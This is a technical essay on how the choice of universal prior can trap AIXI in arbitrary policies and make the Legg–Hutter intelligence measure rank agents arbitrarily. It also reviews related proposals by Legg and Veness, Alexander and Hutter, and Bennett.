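The agent is now practically certain that $\alpha$ gives a reward a quarter of the time. It also knows that $\beta$ would give twice as much reward on average if the threat were empty, but it assigns that possibility a probability of about 0.0099. Its expected reward from pulling $\beta$ is therefore $0.0099 \times 0.5$, or about 0.005, compared with 0.25 from $\alpha$. So it keeps pulling $\alpha$, and would still do so after a million pulls.

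The general proof is this comparison with bounds in place of numbers. Let $a = \pi(h)$ be the action the dogma prescribes after $h$, and $b$ any other action. Write $V^*_{\xi'}(ha)$ for the value of taking $a$ and then acting optimally. While the agent follows $\pi$, the environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ behave identically, so $\pi$ has the same value in $\xi'$ as in $\xi$. If the agent takes $b$ instead, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most its share times the maximum value of 1. Hence, whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$,

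$$V^*_{\xi'}(ha)\;\ge\;V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)\;>\;\varepsilon\;>\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\;\ge\;V^*_{\xi'}(hb)$$

and $a$ is the only optimal action. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a departure is worth at most 0.0099, even if heaven is certain to follow in the absence of the threat. An agent that expects a mere 0.02 from its dogma will therefore stay with it.

### When the agent breaks out

The condition $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$ limits how long the dogmatic prior can keep the agent following $\pi$. The value $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is the reward the agent expects from following $\pi$, and by on-policy convergence it approaches the reward $\pi$ actually yields. If the rewards stop, the agent's expectation will eventually fall too. Once it expects almost nothing from $\pi$, a one per cent chance that the threat is empty is enough to make deviating worthwhile.

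After the agent first departs from the chosen policy, it acts exactly as AIXI with the original mixture $\xi$ would after the same history. If the next percept is not the percept of hell, the weight of $\nu$ drops to zero. If it is, the weight of $\nu$ goes up, but this doesn't affect the agent's choices because every action is worth 0 in $\nu$.

A supervisor who controls the rewards could therefore free the agent from the policy, but only by withholding them consistently. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a reward of 1 every fifty steps or so gives a patient agent an expected value of about 0.02, which is enough to keep it following the policy. The designer of the prior can also choose a much smaller $\varepsilon$. At one in a billion, an occasional stray reward from a faulty sensor might be enough, in which case no supervisor could withhold rewards consistently enough to free the agent.

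Bad luck can also free the agent from the chosen policy. Suppose the policy is to pull a lever that gives reward 1 with probability 0.02. Leaving aside the penalty for deviating, the agent estimates the probability of reward by Laplace's rule, which divides successes plus one by pulls plus two. If the first 98 pulls all fail, the estimate is 1/100, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent follows the policy. This happens with probability $0.98^{98}$, about 14 per cent. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it less likely that bad luck ends the guarantee.

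### From one threat to every policy

The theorem guarantees that AIXI follows the chosen policy only while the expected future reward is high enough. For an agent that discounts future rewards, this is nearly the same as always following the policy. Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy $\pi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture for which AIXI's value is within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$'s in every environment, computable or not.

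The proof chooses a number of steps $k$ so large that less than $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight remains afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 44 steps are enough, since $0.9^{44}$ is about 0.0097. After any history of up to 44 steps, the expected reward of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is positive, because $\xi$ always gives some weight to environments that yield reward later. There are finitely many percepts and actions, so there are finitely many such histories, and one of these positive values is the smallest. The proof then builds a dogmatic prior with a parameter $\varepsilon'$ below that smallest value. Under this prior, AIXI takes $\pi$'s action at each of the first 44 steps, whatever percepts it receives. Its actions may differ from $\pi$'s after that, but the remaining 0.97 per cent of the discount weight is too little for the values of the two policies to differ by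 more than $\varepsilon$.

The restriction to computable policies matters little here. An incomputable policy makes only finitely many choices in its first 44 steps, so a lookup table can store them. Adding any fixed action for later steps turns the table into a computable policy. A dogmatic prior for that policy makes AIXI follow the incomputable one for the first 44 steps, after which discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

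If the agent has a finite lifetime $m$, the approximation becomes exact. For every deterministic policy $\pi$, some universal prior makes $\pi$'s action the only optimal one after every history that $\pi$ can produce within the lifetime. With a lifetime of 10 steps, two levers and two possible percepts, a policy must choose a lever in 1,023 situations, one for each sequence of zero to nine percepts. AIXI can therefore follow any of $2^{1023}$ (about $10^{308}$) different policies, depending on the universal prior.

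Policies that randomise are a minor exception, because no prior can make one the only optimal policy. The value of tossing a coin between two actions is the average of their values, so a coin toss can tie with the best action but never beat it.

### Failures on easy tasks

Leike and Hutter find that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even on simple problems. This holds for each of the several standard kinds they examine, as long as the chosen policy's value stays above some fixed positive level.

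Under this condition, the agent can follow $\pi$ forever, at least in a deterministic computable environment. Following $\pi$ there produces a single infinite history. The agent's estimate of $\pi$'s value is positive at every point in this history and eventually settles close to the true value, so it never drops below some positive level. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than this level, the agent always follows $\pi$. The designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ with the environment in mind, but the same $\varepsilon$ works in every environment where the agent's estimate stays above it.

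In the first case, sequence prediction, the agent guesses the next bit of a computable sequence and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\pi$ be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is 0.369 just before a correct guess and never falls below 0.299. A dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ therefore makes the agent follow $\pi$, unless early uncertainty lowers the value the agent expects from $\pi$ below 0.01. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would prevent that. The agent then receives a third of the possible reward, although guessing at random would earn half on average.

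This failure is odd because the agent can predict the right answers. With only two options, any predictor could learn them from the agent's record of wrong guesses. If the agent models everything except the threat well, it predicts the next bit correctly but answers with the other one, because it assigns 99 per cent probability to being sent to hell for the right answer.

In this task, the dogmatic prior fails to control a very short-sighted agent. Hutter showed in his 2005 book that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it has a constant horizon of one step, meaning that it counts only the next reward. Leike and Hutter explain this by saying that no threat of hell can deter such a hedonistic agent. That is slightly too simple, because hell in the dogmatic environment begins at the step where the agent departs from $\pi$, so even this agent takes it into account. The agent departs because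 a wrong guess also earns no reward. Once it has learned that $\pi$'s next guess is wrong, following $\pi$ is worth almost 0, which is less than a one per cent chance of a reward of 1. With the levers, where $\alpha$ gives a reward a quarter of the time, the same agent would compare an expected reward of 0.25 for pulling $\alpha$ with 0.005 for departing, and would keep pulling $\alpha$ forever.

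The horizon also doesn't need to be exactly one step. Under geometric discounting with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma$ below about 0.105, an agent that knows the bit sequence deviates from the policy when the policy's next two guesses are wrong. For any larger $\gamma$, the correct guess two steps away is enough to keep the agent following the policy.

The second case is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among arms with fixed but unknown expected rewards. The example with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is one. In general, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a positive expected reward. The third case is a Markov decision process, in which AIXI can get stuck in any loop that gives some reward. For example, suppose one of ten rooms in a circle gives a reward of 1 per visit, and an adjacent eleventh room gives 1 at every step. A dogmatic agent can circle the ten rooms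 forever, getting a tenth of the attainable reward, even though it could enter the eleventh room and come back at any time.

Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents in general are vulnerable to bad priors, not just those with a class of environments as large as AIXI's, if the environments react to actions and the designer can reweigh the class at will. They name one exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes combined with an effective horizon that grows without bound. In an ergodic process the agent can always get back to any state it has left, so the class contains no permanent hell for a prior to give weight to. A prior can still make the agent expect a very long punishment. But as the agent's horizon grows, any finite punishment eventually becomes short by comparison, and so worth risking for what the agent may learn. Hutter proved that the value of the Bayes-optimal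 policy converges to the optimum in this setting.

### A prior that makes every action equal

Each policy needs its own dogmatic prior. For an agent with a finite lifetime $m$, Leike and Hutter also construct a single universal prior, the indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal.

This construction changes the universal machine directly. Suppose there are two actions, written 0 and 1. Programs for the new machine $U'$ begin with a string $s$ of $m$ bits, followed by an ordinary program $p$ for the original machine $U$. The new machine runs $p$ on $U$, but first combines each action with the corresponding bit of $s$ by "exclusive or" (xor), which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ:

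$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t}) = U(p,\;a_{1:t}\ \mathrm{xor}\ s_{1:t})$$

A 0 in $s$ leaves the action unchanged, and a 1 swaps it for the other action. After step $m$, all actions are left unchanged. When $s$ is all zeros, $U'$ can run everything $U$ can for the agent's whole lifetime, so $U'$ is still universal.

For a lifetime of one step, $s$ is a single bit. Suppose that under the original mixture $\xi$, the expected reward is 0.9 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 0. In the new mixture, half the weight belongs to programs that swap the actions and half to programs that don't. The expected reward is then $\frac12 \times 0.9 + \frac12 \times 0.2 = 0.55$ for action 1 and $\frac12 \times 0.2 + \frac12 \times 0.9 = 0.55$ for action 0, so the agent is indifferent between them.

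For longer lifetimes the argument is the same. Whatever $m$ actions the agent takes, combining them with all $2^m$ possible strings $s$ gives every action sequence exactly once, so the probability of any percepts is the average over all action sequences:

$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=2^{-m}\sum_{s_{1:m}}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,s_{1:m})$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the agent's actions. The one-time pad in cryptography works the same way: adding a random string to a message produces a ciphertext that is independent of the message. Learning doesn't help either, because the agent may learn from the first reward whether its first action was swapped, but the bit for the second step is an independent coin toss. For problems with more than two actions, addition modulo the number of actions replaces xor.

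Under this prior, AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Always pulling the same lever, acting at random, and doing the opposite of what AIXI would do under $\xi$ are all optimal. However, the machine $U'$ is built for a particular $m$, and the theorem fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff's predictor has a comparable weakness, since its error bound gives no guarantee about the first $m$ symbols if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than $m$ bits.

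In his thesis, Leike adds a third construction, the Gödel prior, for AIXI$tl$. This is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which considers only policies whose programs are at most $l$ long and run for at most time $t$ per step. It follows the policy with the highest value that it can certify by a formal proof. The Gödel prior uses a universal machine for which the chosen formal system can prove almost nothing about the machine's computations, so the agent has hardly any certified values to act on.

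### A dogmatic agent in a gridworld

Aslanides (2016) tried a dogmatic prior in *AIXIjs*, a program that demonstrates simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. The program uses a short list of environments instead of the class of all computable ones, and it samples plans at random, typically six steps deep, instead of searching fully through possible futures.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, where the agent starts in a corner. The agent receives a reward of −1 for a step on an empty square and −10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser somewhere in the maze gives a reward of 100 with a fixed probability, set to 0.75 in Aslanides's experiments. The agent sees only which neighbouring squares are walls, so it has to find the dispenser by trying squares.

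In the dogmatic run, Aslanides gave the agent a prior that assigned high probability, though less than 1, to the adjacent squares being traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was only 1 per step. The agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and never received a positive reward, although the real grid contained no traps.

Such a prior must make the agent believe in the trap strongly enough to prefer waiting. Suppose, optimistically, that a safe square would immediately give the agent the dispenser's average of 75 per step. If $p$ is the probability of a trap, moving is worth $-5p + 75(1-p)$ per step, which is less than the $-1$ for waiting when $p$ exceeds 0.95. The trap's penalty is enough to deter the agent even though it is only half the penalty for bumping into a wall.

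The run illustrates the theorem but does not test it, because its traps penalize the agent for its position rather than for deviating from a policy. With beliefs like these, the outcome can be worked out by arithmetic alone, without relying on the software, which produced an unexplained result in another experiment. There, agents that seek out unpredictable percepts collected more reward than the Bayesian reward-seeker, although they differed only in their goal. Aslanides considered a bug in the planning code as an explanation, thought it rather implausible, and left the result as an open problem.

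A prior can also mislead the agent in the opposite direction. Aslanides compared two models of the grid. In the first, there is exactly one dispenser, so an agent that finds it knows there are no others. In the second, each square separately has a high prior probability of being a dispenser. With the second model, the agent sometimes found the only dispenser and then walked away from it to look for more. It explored considerably more of the grid than with the first model but earned considerably less reward.

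### Does the agent make a mistake?

The dogmatic agent acts as it should given its beliefs. A person who is 99 per cent sure that a wire is live, and whose life is tolerable, is right not to touch it to find out. Any agent that maximises expected reward would do the same with those beliefs, and every such agent needs some prior. On this view, AIXI acts correctly on the prior its designer gave it, and the mistake is the designer's choice of prior.

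The agent's experience gives it no reason for doubt either. As long as it follows the chosen policy, its predictions are identical to those of the undogmatic mixture $\xi$. It is wrong only about what would happen if it deviated, and because it never deviates, it never observes the error.

The dogmatic prior works by making a threat probable. This differs from Pascal's mugging, a superficially similar thought experiment in which a stranger threatens something so terrible that an expected-value maximiser pays up, however improbable the threat. The mugger relies on stakes that grow faster than the probability shrinks, whereas AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so its worst possible loss is modest. A common remedy for Pascal's mugging is to ignore very small probabilities, but that would do harm here because the small probability, 0.0099, is the probability that the threat is empty. An agent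 that rounded it down to zero would have no reason to leave $\pi$ even if its rewards stopped altogether.

An objection to the agent has to address its prior, not just its behaviour. Suppose two theories of physics agree with all observations so far, and an experiment could decide between them but would destroy the universe if the first is true. Whether it is wise or superstitious to refrain depends on how plausible the first theory was before the experiment. The same reasoning stops people from jumping off cliffs to see what happens, and stops some believers from leaving a religion that threatens them with damnation. The dogmatic prior is different because no observation or argument supports its 99 per cent.

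The dogmatic prior is also lopsided. For every environment that punishes a departure from $\pi$ with hell, the class contains another that rewards the same departure with heaven. If a prior gave both equal weight, their effects would cancel, and the agent would decide on other grounds. The dogmatic prior gives most of the weight to the environment with hell and very little to the one with heaven. It is reasonable to object that this is unfair, but the definition of a universal prior doesn't require fairness between environments.

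One can even describe the dogmatic agent as having no false beliefs. AIXI maximises a sum in which each environment's weight is multiplied by the value achieved there, and its behaviour doesn't reveal whether a weight expresses how probable the environment is or how much the agent cares about what happens in it. If the weights express how much it cares, the dogmatic agent cares a hundred times as much about worlds with a hell in them as about otherwise identical worlds without one. A designer who cares about the actual world would still hardly want to build it.

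A more practical reply is to educate the agent during a training period, when human operators could override its choices and force it to try other actions. This works at once against the dogmatic prior, because a single forced departure from the policy followed by anything other than hell reduces the weight of $\nu$ to zero. But a different prior can put its weight on an environment where departures are harmless for the first million steps and lead to hell afterwards, and a million steps of training would give no evidence against that environment. Training also can't correct some false beliefs about rewards. An agent might start out convinced that wonderful things will happen if somebody blows up the sun, and its trainers could not let it test this belief.

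## Why Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on the prior

A dogmatic AIXI acts optimally under its own prior but looks foolish to anyone with a different one. A neutral measure of intelligence could settle the disagreement, but the best-known candidate, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), also depends on a universal prior. Under some choices of that prior, an agent that does nothing can score near the top of the scale and AIXI near the bottom.

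### From a sentence to a number

Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To turn this into a formula, they express goals as rewards and take the widest range of environments that a computer could simulate, which is all the computable ones. The intelligence of a policy, written Υ (upsilon), is its weighted average value over these environments:

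$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

All values are those at the start, and the weights are $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$. Leike and Hutter added the subscript $\xi$, which is missing from the 2007 formula, to show which universal mixture supplies the weights. They also use discounting and the larger class of lower semicomputable environments. Legg and Hutter had avoided discounting by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. They wanted a single definition, "not a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter" such as the discount rate, but the universal machine is also a free parameter.

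Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

In another of their examples, a stranger points to twenty ten-dollar notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets each note only by saying yes. After a dozen rounds, a clever player says yes every time, but in round 13 the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still want the clever player to score higher on average, so the prior must give more weight to environments where patterns continue than to those with a special rule for round 13.

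*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the Legg–Hutter measure.

### AIXI comes top by construction

A policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every rival $\tilde\pi$,

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu-V^{\pi}_\nu\big)\le 0$$

This condition means that no rival policy's weighted gains over $\pi$ exceed its weighted losses. Splitting the sum gives $\Upsilon_\xi(\tilde\pi)\le\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)$ for every rival $\tilde\pi$, so a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has maximal intelligence. Since $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in the mixture, both conditions are equivalent to Bayes optimality at the start. Full Bayes optimality requires slightly more, because it covers every history, including those that the policy's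 own actions rule out. For example, if a policy never pulls $\beta$, what it would do after pulling $\beta$ doesn't affect its score.

AIXI therefore has maximal intelligence by definition. Hutter constructed an "intelligence order relation" in his 2005 book to match the equations for AIXI, and he and Legg later derived Υ from it. They nevertheless present AIXI's maximal intelligence as a reason to regard it as perhaps the perfect theoretical artificial intelligence.

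### Which scores are possible

Every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains both heaven, which adds its full weight to every policy's score, and hell, which adds nothing. A policy that minimises expected reward in $\xi$ gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter call such a policy AIXI's twin sister. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns a reward minimiser into a maximiser.

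Computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score that any policy attains, because a lookup table can store a policy's choices up to the point where discounting makes the rest negligible. At $\gamma = 0.9$, storing the choices for the first 44 steps again brings the difference below 0.01. With two possible percepts, the table has $2^{44}-1$ entries, about 17.6 trillion. A table of AIXI's choices exists and scores almost as high as AIXI, though there may be no method for finding the right entries. Legg and Hutter would not have objected to this, because they judge agents only by performance, regardless of what is inside them.

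Leike and Hutter add that no computable policy reaches the maximum exactly, since AIXI is incomputable. This holds only if the agent's lifetime is unlimited, because if the lifetime is finite, a table can cover every step that counts.

Computable policies need not fill the whole range between the lowest and the highest score, however. Consider an environment $\nu$ where the first action decides everything, $\alpha$ leading to heaven and $\beta$ to hell, and give it nearly all the weight:

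$$\xi' = 0.999\,\nu + 0.001\,\xi$$

A policy that starts with $\alpha$ scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with $\beta$ scores less than 0.001. No deterministic policy scores in between, whatever it does after the first step. Randomised policies can reach the scores in between. For example, a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as its first action scores about one half.

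### AIXI at the bottom and "do nothing" at the top

Leike and Hutter derive three corollaries from their bad priors. The first is that for any universal mixture $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is another mixture $\xi'$ whose AIXI scores within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum under $\xi$:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi^*_{\xi'}) < \min_\pi \Upsilon_\xi(\pi)+\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi^*_{\xi'}$ is an AIXI for $\xi'$. The proof starts with a computable policy that scores within $\varepsilon/2$ of the minimum, such as a lookup table of the twin sister's first choices. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI's value differ from this policy's by less than $\varepsilon/2$ in every environment in the class. The mixture $\xi$ is one of these environments, so AIXI scores within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

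For the second corollary, keep AIXI as it is and rig the measure. Let $a_1$ be the first action of a deterministic AIXI. Build an environment $\nu$ in which $a_1$ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and let

$$\xi'=(1-\varepsilon)\,\nu+\varepsilon\,\xi$$

AIXI receives no reward in $\nu$, so it scores at most $\varepsilon$ under $\xi'$. Any policy that starts with a different action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof does not require a dogmatic prior, and it applies to every other deterministic policy too.

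This doesn't work against a policy that acts at random. Suppose an agent picks one of two levers at random at every step, and another policy earns a reward of 1 throughout. With probability at least $2^{-t}$, the random agent makes the same choices as the successful policy for the first $t$ steps and collects the same rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, this guarantees it a score of about 0.09. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it never needs to randomise.

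By the third corollary, for any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some universal mixture gives $\pi$ a score within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. One such policy is to always do nothing, if doing nothing is an available action.

Leike and Hutter prove this with the dogmatic prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score under its own prior. Under the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI's value is within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$'s, so $\pi$'s score is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. If the weights are normalized to sum to 1, $\pi$ has the same score as under $\xi$, because the threat of hell only lowers the scores of policies that depart from $\pi$. For example, if a policy of doing nothing scored 0.3 under $\xi$, it still scores 0.3 under the dogmatic prior for that policy, and no policy scores more than $0.3 + \varepsilon$.

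Changing the prior can also raise the score of a policy $\pi$ directly. Suppose an environment $\rho$ gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent first departs from $\pi$, and 0 forever after. Under the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)\rho+\varepsilon\xi$, $\pi$ scores more than $1-\varepsilon$. No policy can reach 1, so $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

### How far the invariance theorem helps

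Legg and Hutter concede in *Universal Intelligence* that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents, though a few paragraphs later they list "objective" among the measure's properties. They defend the measure by arguing that a change of machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor, which "affords us some protection".

The protection is slight. For a compiler of $c$ bits, it guarantees only that

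$$\Upsilon_{\xi'}(\pi)\ge 2^{-c}\,\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi)$$

If the compiler between two machines is only ten bits long, a score of 0.9 on one guarantees a score of only about 0.0009 on the other. The compiler adds at most a constant to a predictor's total error, but here it multiplies the guaranteed score by 2^-10, and scores already lie between 0 and 1.

A prior also doesn't have to be extreme to reverse a ranking. In the two-lever example, always pulling $\beta$ outscores always pulling $\alpha$ if the program for $\nu_1$ is two bits shorter than the program for $\nu_2$, and the order reverses if the program for $\nu_2$ is two bits shorter.

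Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor among simple machines, at least for highly intelligent agents. The corollaries don't refute this, because they use specially built machines. But the expectation depends on a definition of which machines are simple, and the measure doesn't provide one.

### No ranking holds under every prior

One might give up on scores and ask only for a ranking that all universal priors agree on. Suppose that $\pi$ scores at least as high as $\tilde\pi$ under every universal prior. Then $\pi$ must do at least as well in every single environment. Otherwise there would be an environment $\nu$ where $\pi$ does worse by some amount $d>0$, and one could choose the mixture $(1-\delta)\nu+\delta\xi$. Under this mixture

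$$\Upsilon(\tilde\pi)-\Upsilon(\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,d-\delta$$

which is positive if $\delta < d/(1+d)$. For a difference of 0.1, a weight of 0.91 on $\nu$ is enough to put $\tilde\pi$ ahead.

Suppose further that $\pi$ scores strictly higher under at least one prior. Then it must also do better in at least one environment, so it dominates $\tilde\pi$. But every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, so no policy dominates $\tilde\pi$. Therefore no policy scores higher than another under every universal prior. If the values of two policies differ in some environment, as they do for AIXI and its twin sister, each policy scores higher than the other under some universal prior.

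The banknote example shows how this happens. The clever player is ahead as long as the special rule for round 13 makes an environment's program longer. On a machine with a very short program for this game, the dim player can be ahead.

Comparing agents by vote doesn't avoid the problem either. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) treats two agents as candidates in an election where each environment votes, through its rewards, for the more intelligent one, so no numerical scores are needed. But by the triviality theorem, any two different candidates each get some votes, so the method needs a rule for which coalitions of environments win. An ultrafilter is a rule that settles this for every possible coalition. There are many ultrafilters, and with the simplest kind, a single environment's vote determines the result of every election.

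### A practical test on one machine

Υ is incomputable, but one can estimate it by sampling. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. It generates random programs, runs each one as an environment for the agent, and averages the rewards. The average needs no explicit weights, because each additional bit halves the probability of drawing a program.

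The reference machine runs a version of BF, an eight-symbol programming language, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction for random numbers. Rewards range from −100 to 100. Each program may take up to 1,000 computation steps per cycle, and about 90 per cent stay within this limit. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether the sign of all its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0.

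Legg and Veness tested a random agent, a simple agent that tracks the average reward of each action, several versions of Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning method), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. With episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order they had expected. The random agent scored 0 and MC-AIXI scored highest. MC-AIXI did comparatively worse in shorter episodes because it learns slowly. The results were similar with tapes of 2, 5, 10 or 20 symbols, and with the order of observation and reward reversed.

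This is evidence that a simple machine can give sensible results. But it comes from a single machine with small variations, and Legg and Veness call the dependence on the machine perhaps the "most worrying" problem with the measure. They take some comfort in BF being the first machine they tried. They add that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, and one like Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. A more complex machine could resemble the real world, with each kind of problem coming up as often as it does in reality, but building it would require knowing those frequencies.

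They also claim that AIXI will do well on any machine if it can practise on sample environments before the test. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, published four years later, is a counterexample, because a dogmatic agent would also keep to its policy during practice.

### What symmetry fixes

The sign bit in AIQ removes one kind of bias, and Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, worked out the theory behind it. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and define two kinds of dual. The dual $\bar\mu$ of an environment $\mu$ reverses the sign of every reward. The dual $\bar\pi$ of an agent $\pi$ acts as $\pi$ would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. If both are replaced by their duals, the history is the same except for the signs, so

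$$V^{\bar\pi}_{\bar\mu}=-V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

A universal machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual. To make a machine symmetric, Alexander and Hutter require each program to begin with the keyword POS, which runs it as usual, or NEG, which runs it with all rewards negated. On a symmetric machine, $\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=-\Upsilon(\pi)$.

An agent that ignores rewards, such as one that does nothing or always repeats a fixed action, is its own dual, so it must score 0. Each environment has a dual with the same weight, which cancels whatever reward the agent gets in the original. For example, the environment that rewards doing nothing now has a dual that punishes doing nothing. The third corollary therefore loses much of its force, because "do nothing" can no longer score near the maximum when the maximum is well above 0.

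But the construction works for every machine of the required type, so it allows many symmetric machines, and some of them are bad. For example, under the indifference prior, an agent's actions have no effect on its expected reward during its lifetime. This remains true after the keywords are added, so every policy scores 0 and "do nothing" ties for the highest score.

Symmetry also fails to protect agents that do respond to rewards. The sensible learner stays with lever $\alpha$ if the first pull paid and switches to $\beta$ if it didn't, while the perverse learner does the reverse. In one environment, the first pull always pays 1. After that, repeating the same lever leads to −1 forever, and switching leads to 1 forever. The dual environment reverses the sign of every reward. With a discount of 0.9, the values are as follows:

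| Environment | Sensible learner | Perverse learner | Always α |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pull pays 1, then repeating leads to −1 forever and switching to 1 forever | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Dual: first pull pays −1, then repeating leads to 1 forever and switching to −1 forever | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

A symmetric prior can give each of these two environments 49.5 per cent of the weight. The perverse learner then scores close to 0.9, while the sensible one scores close to −0.9, far below an agent that always pulls $\alpha$. AIXI with this prior would make the perverse choice at its second step. Alexander and Hutter suggest a similar symmetry for the names of actions, but this wouldn't help here, because swapping the levers' names leaves both environments unchanged.

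Alexander and Hutter also consider taking the absolute value of the score, reasoning that someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers. By that measure, the two learners are about equally intelligent.

They reply to the charge of subjectivity that dependence on the machine may be useful. To measure intelligence at chess, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. This is reasonable if the purpose of the test is clear, but the score can't be interpreted unless the machine is named.

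### Bennett's alternative

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that a deeper error lies behind Leike and Hutter's results. Let $f_1$ be a program, $f_2$ the machine that interprets it, and $f_3$ the world in which it succeeds or fails. Success depends on $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. A different interpreter would change what the program does, so a claim about $f_1$ alone is subjective. Bennett calls the belief in intelligent software "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

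This argument confuses the machine that interprets the agent's program with the universal machine in the measure. Υ applies to a policy, which already specifies what the agent does after every history, whatever hardware it runs on. A different interpreter would produce a different policy. The universal machine determines the weights of the environments, so changing it gives the same policy a different score. Leike and Hutter's corollaries concern only changes to the universal machine. They do support the claim in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) that the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal, as long as "optimal" means within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

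Bennett's alternative replaces simplicity with what he calls weakness. He describes the world as a set of states and a body as a finite vocabulary of facts about those states. A task consists of inputs and a list of the correct ways to complete them, and a policy is a statement that restricts the completions. The learner should choose the weakest policy that fits the examples so far, regardless of its length. The weakest policy is the one compatible with the most other statements. Bennett reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this rule generalised 110 to 500 per cent better than choosing the simplest policy.

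Bennett's claim that weakness is objectively optimal assumes a fixed vocabulary and equally probable tasks. He defends the equal probabilities by saying that any other distribution would mean the environment favors some goals over others. But equal probabilities are also a prior, and the vocabulary determines which tasks there are, so its role is much like that of the universal machine in Υ.

Giving every task equal probability also doesn't seem to favour weak policies under the definitions in Bennett's 2023 paper. For any set of inputs, a policy is correct for exactly one list of outputs, so every policy is correct for about the same number of tasks, apart from borderline cases. The arithmetic experiments may well show a real advantage for weak policies, but if so, it probably comes from the kind of task that people set.

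In the 2025 survey, Bennett compares agents without weights. One agent is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and at least one more. This is dominance with tasks in place of environments. If the tasks include the buddy environments from the triviality proof, then any two agents that would act differently after a history they could both reach each complete a task the other fails, so neither is more adaptable.

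### The measure in current use

Legg and Hutter still use their measure in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper they wrote with twelve colleagues. They define a scale of machine intelligence that runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), at about the level of a median human, through artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms large groups of experts at nearly everything, to AIXI as the theoretical endpoint. They take "inspiration" from the Legg–Hutter score, but they say their use of it is "not literal" and don't calculate any scores.

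For this purpose the choice of machine matters less. A system that outperforms thousands of experts at almost every task people care about will rank above a single human under any prior that gives most of the weight to such tasks. But human interests then determine the weights, rather than program length. Genewein, Legg, Hutter and their colleagues consider restricting the measure in this way, and note that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

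Their report states the dependence on the prior only in part. It claims optimality only under the universal prior, but it also says that AIXI must eventually outperform more specialised algorithms, given the same training data, as the set of test tasks broadens and approaches the Legg–Hutter score. That holds only if the tasks are weighted by AIXI's own prior. The second corollary shows that a test can include every computable environment and still give AIXI close to the minimum score.

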